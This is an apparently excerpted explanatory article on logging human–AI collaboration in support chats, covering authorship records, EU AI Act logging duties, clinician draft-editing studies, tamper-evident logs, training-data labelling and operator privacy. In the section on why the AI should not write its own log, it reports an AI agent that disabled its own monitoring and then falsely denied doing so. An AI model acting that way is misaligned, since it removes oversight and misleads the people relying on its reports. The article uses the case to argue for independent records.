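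The record should also include the events between these rows. The company's rule for disputed promises triggered the escalation at 14:03:22, and Maria accepted the chat at 14:06:05. She had the draft of message 4 open for eight seconds before sending it. The draft of message 5 appeared at 14:06:45. She opened all three bills at 14:07:10 and sent the message about a minute later. She handed the conversation back at 14:09:30.

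The record needs to show the exact version of the AI. Kainan and Hershman, who work at the software company JFrog, propose a format for records of AI agents' work in *Agentic process evidence* (2026). It has separate fields for the model that a company requested and the model that actually ran. In their example, the first field gives a model's general name and the second gives a dated release. The phone company should also store the version of its own instructions to the AI, because a badly worded instruction could cause one-month refunds just as easily as a new model could.

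"Approver" means only that Maria pressed send. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) treats the person directing the work as its author, no matter how much of it an AI produced. A quality standard that applied to that project requires someone other than the originator to verify the work. By those rules, nobody independently checked message 5, because Maria was both its author and its approver.

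### Which disputes can it settle?

The record is most useful in disputes about what the software and the operator did. If the company pays only €18, the sent text proves that Maria offered €54. If a manager suspects that the AI invented the larger amount, the draft shows that Maria chose it. If other customers complain about one-month refunds, the manager can look up every draft from version 7.2 with the same mistake.

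A dispute about notices is harder to settle. The record can show that the chat window displayed "Maria has left the chat" a minute before message 7, but the customer may not have looked. The record also can't establish whether anyone promised that the discount would last until December. A salesperson may have done so in a shop a year earlier, but the chat contains only the customer's account and Maria's decision to accept it.

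The record also can't fully show whether Maria read a draft. Eight seconds is enough to read a short apology, but she could have spent them looking at another chat. Very short times are more informative, since an operator who sends a 200-word draft after two seconds hasn't read it. For message 5, the bills Maria opened are better evidence than the timing, because she needed them to work out the right amount.

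A complete history of edits can also be ambiguous. *Who Shaped What?* (2026), a study of image editing with AI, found that people's own view of who had contributed what didn't always match the stored history. Repeated revisions could mean that someone was still directing the work or had eventually given up, and the same is true when an operator requests four drafts and sends the fourth. The study suggests letting people explain which decisions were theirs. In a chat, the software could ask for a brief reason whenever an operator changes an amount, and Maria might type "overpaid for three months".

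When a person supervises the AI, the record should also show how long each AI reply waited before it was sent and whether the supervisor had a way to stop it. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a European Commission forum, a user argues that a log can show that a person overrode an AI without showing that the AI's action was still reversible. Similarly, if message 8 went out as soon as the AI had written it, Maria had no time to stop it, even if the record lists her as watching.

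### What companies and hospitals have to log

The EU's AI Act doesn't yet require companies to keep such a record. Article 12 will require high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, so that people can spot risks and monitor how the systems work. High-risk systems include those used for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and those in certain regulated products covered by Annex I, such as some medical devices. A chatbot that answers questions about phone bills normally falls outside both groups.

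The logging duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days earlier, changed the timetable. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 for Annex III and August 2028 for Annex I.

*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) explains that companies that provide or use high-risk systems will have to keep the logs for at least six months. For companies that use the systems, the European Commission's *Article 26* page limits this to logs under their control and allows exceptions in other laws, especially on data protection. Six months can be too short for a dispute. More than a year passed between Moffatt's chat with Air Canada's chatbot and the tribunal's ruling, so a company should stop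 deleting a conversation's records once the customer complains.

The logs that Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires may not show how a human and an AI worked together. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical logs of inputs, outputs and errors miss failures of delegation and oversight. It proposes also recording changes of authority, the points where a human was supposed to check, attempts to repair misunderstandings, and who made the final decision, and comparing the role the company declared for the AI with the one it actually played. The paper applies this scheme only to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* and an invented hiring process, so it hasn't shown that the extra entries would change the outcome of real disputes.

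Hospitals' electronic health record systems already keep audit logs, which automatically list who opened or changed a patient's file and when. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, most live trials of AI-drafted replies took place in the message inbox of one such system, Epic.

Timings from health care show how little they can reveal about checking. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports the median number of seconds that clinicians took between reading a message and acting on it, and then to write the reply:

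| How the clinician replied | Before acting | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Started from a blank reply | 34 seconds | 88 seconds |
| Had a draft but kept less than 10% of it | 54 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Kept 10% or more of the draft | 53 seconds | 74 seconds |

The extra 19 or 20 seconds before acting may be time spent reading the draft. But clinicians who discarded nearly all of it took as long as those who used it, so this delay can't show whether someone rejected the draft or relied on it. Total response times were similar across the groups.

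These timings are more useful for comparing groups than for judging one person. One study that Hu and colleagues reviewed used reading and reply times to compare 25 doctors who got drafts immediately with 27 who got them later and a control group of 70.

Keeping both the draft and the final text shows what people changed. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* compared the two versions of 200 medical notes and counted 556 insertions, 393 deletions and 855 replacements, or about nine changes per note. Like edit distance, these counts don't distinguish a corrected dose from a new adjective, so someone still has to read the changes.

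### Why shouldn't the AI write its own log?

The chat platform should write the record, because every message and button press passes through it and it can store them without interpreting them. An AI's account of its own work may be incomplete or false. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* found that AI-written summaries of work sessions shortened or obscured what the AI had decided. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an OpenAI agent removed a program's monitoring and then falsely told the user that it hadn't.

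Kainan and Hershman recommend keeping the logs where the AI can't reach them. When a piece of work is finished, such as a support case with a ticket number, their software would compute a digest of each log and sign a statement tying those digests to the case. A digest is a short code that changes if the log is altered. If someone later changed "€18" to "€54" in the logged draft of message 5, the log would no longer match its digest in the signed statement.

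A signature can't show that the original entries were true or complete, and it doesn't stop anyone from deleting the whole record. Kainan and Hershman acknowledge both limits, and they describe a design without reporting on its use. The phone company could number its entries so that a missing one leaves a gap, unless it was cut from the end of the record. The company could also send the customer a copy when the chat closes. The company couldn't alter that copy, so it would help if the customer doubts the company's version.

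### How the record feeds the next model

A company can use past conversations to train the next version of its AI. The simplest method gives the model the start of a conversation and makes it more likely to produce the reply that followed. Another method uses pairs of replies and makes the model more likely to produce one than the other. Whenever an operator corrects a draft, the original and the corrected version form such a pair.

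Message 5 is a good example because Maria fixed a real mistake, but the training data also need to show why €54 was right. If they include all three bills and Maria's note about overpaying for three months, the model can learn to count the months. If they include only the latest bill, it may just learn to give bigger refunds.

Wrong authorship data would make the AI learn from its own unreviewed text. If the platform stored everything an operator sends as human writing, AI drafts sent unchanged would enter the training data as human replies. Taobao's workers sent about four out of five of the drafts they used without changing them.

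Many of those replies may be good, but the mistakes that operators miss would enter the training data as examples of good human work. In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts, that would include all 33 or so faulty drafts that operators missed. If several of them offered one month's refund instead of three, the next model could make that mistake more often, and its operators would again miss some of the cases.

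If a company left all unchanged drafts out of the training data, the model would learn only from drafts that someone had changed, and might start rewriting replies that were already fine. The company could include unchanged drafts that a second person has checked against the customer's account. To find unchanged drafts, the platform has to store "drafted by AI, sent unchanged" separately from "written by Maria". The role labels that a model receives during a chat can't show this distinction.

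### Surveillance, privacy and empty approvals

Managers could use a record that times every draft to rank operators. A manager who sees Maria spend 90 seconds on a refund that a colleague approves in ten might push her to speed up, which would make mistakes more likely. Rewarding longer times wouldn't help, because operators could leave drafts open while they do something else.

However, the same record can protect operators. If Maria had sent €18, the record could show that three other customers were waiting and that her screen displayed only the latest bill. The company could give managers figures only for whole teams, open an individual's record only after a complaint or for a random check, and let operators see their own records. A later manager can break these promises, so it's safer to collect less.

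Under Regulation 157, the car has to monitor signs that the driver is available, such as blinking and head movements, but the recorder needs to store only that the car issued a takeover request because the driver was unavailable. A chat platform can likewise log that an operator accepted a conversation and keep no mouse movements or webcam pictures. The AI Act may also deter some misuse of these records. It classes AI that monitors and evaluates workers as high-risk, so a company that used AI to score its operators from the records would face extra duties once those rules apply.

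Recording who supervised an AI can conflict with privacy too. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company whose logs showed which customer organisation was using its AI, but not which person was overseeing it. The Act will require some high-risk systems to identify the people who verify results, and according to the study, adding this could raise data privacy concerns. Where a name isn't necessary, the phone company could store a code for Maria and keep the key elsewhere.

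Drafts create a second set of text about customers, including mistakes they never saw. For instance, an AI might mix up two people's bills in a draft, which stays in the record even though the operator discards it. The company can reduce this risk by storing the text separately from the changes of control and deleting it sooner. It could delete discarded drafts after a few weeks unless there is a complaint, but a customer who complains late may find that the evidence is gone.

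Studies of handoffs don't need to identify anyone. When investigators retrieve a car's entries together with its crash data, Regulation 157 lets national law require them to leave out the date, the exact time and anything that identifies the vehicle or its owner. Time differences replace the clock times. A study of waiting times likewise needs only the interval, such as the 163 seconds between an escalation and an operator accepting the chat.

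The record could also make token review look real. If operators send 1,000 drafts without reading them, the approver column will still show 1,000 approvals. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) similarly argues that a record can satisfy the letter of the AI Act's logging duty and still fail to show that effective oversight was possible. A company might use the approvals to argue that its staff "properly reviewed" the drafts, and so avoid labelling them in the EU.

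Keeping no record wouldn't improve the review, and the timings would at least show which operators approve long drafts within a second. The company can also rename the column to "sent by" and store the results of planted-error tests beside it. If operators caught only a third of the planted mistakes, it would be hard to claim that they had carefully checked all 1,000 drafts they approved.
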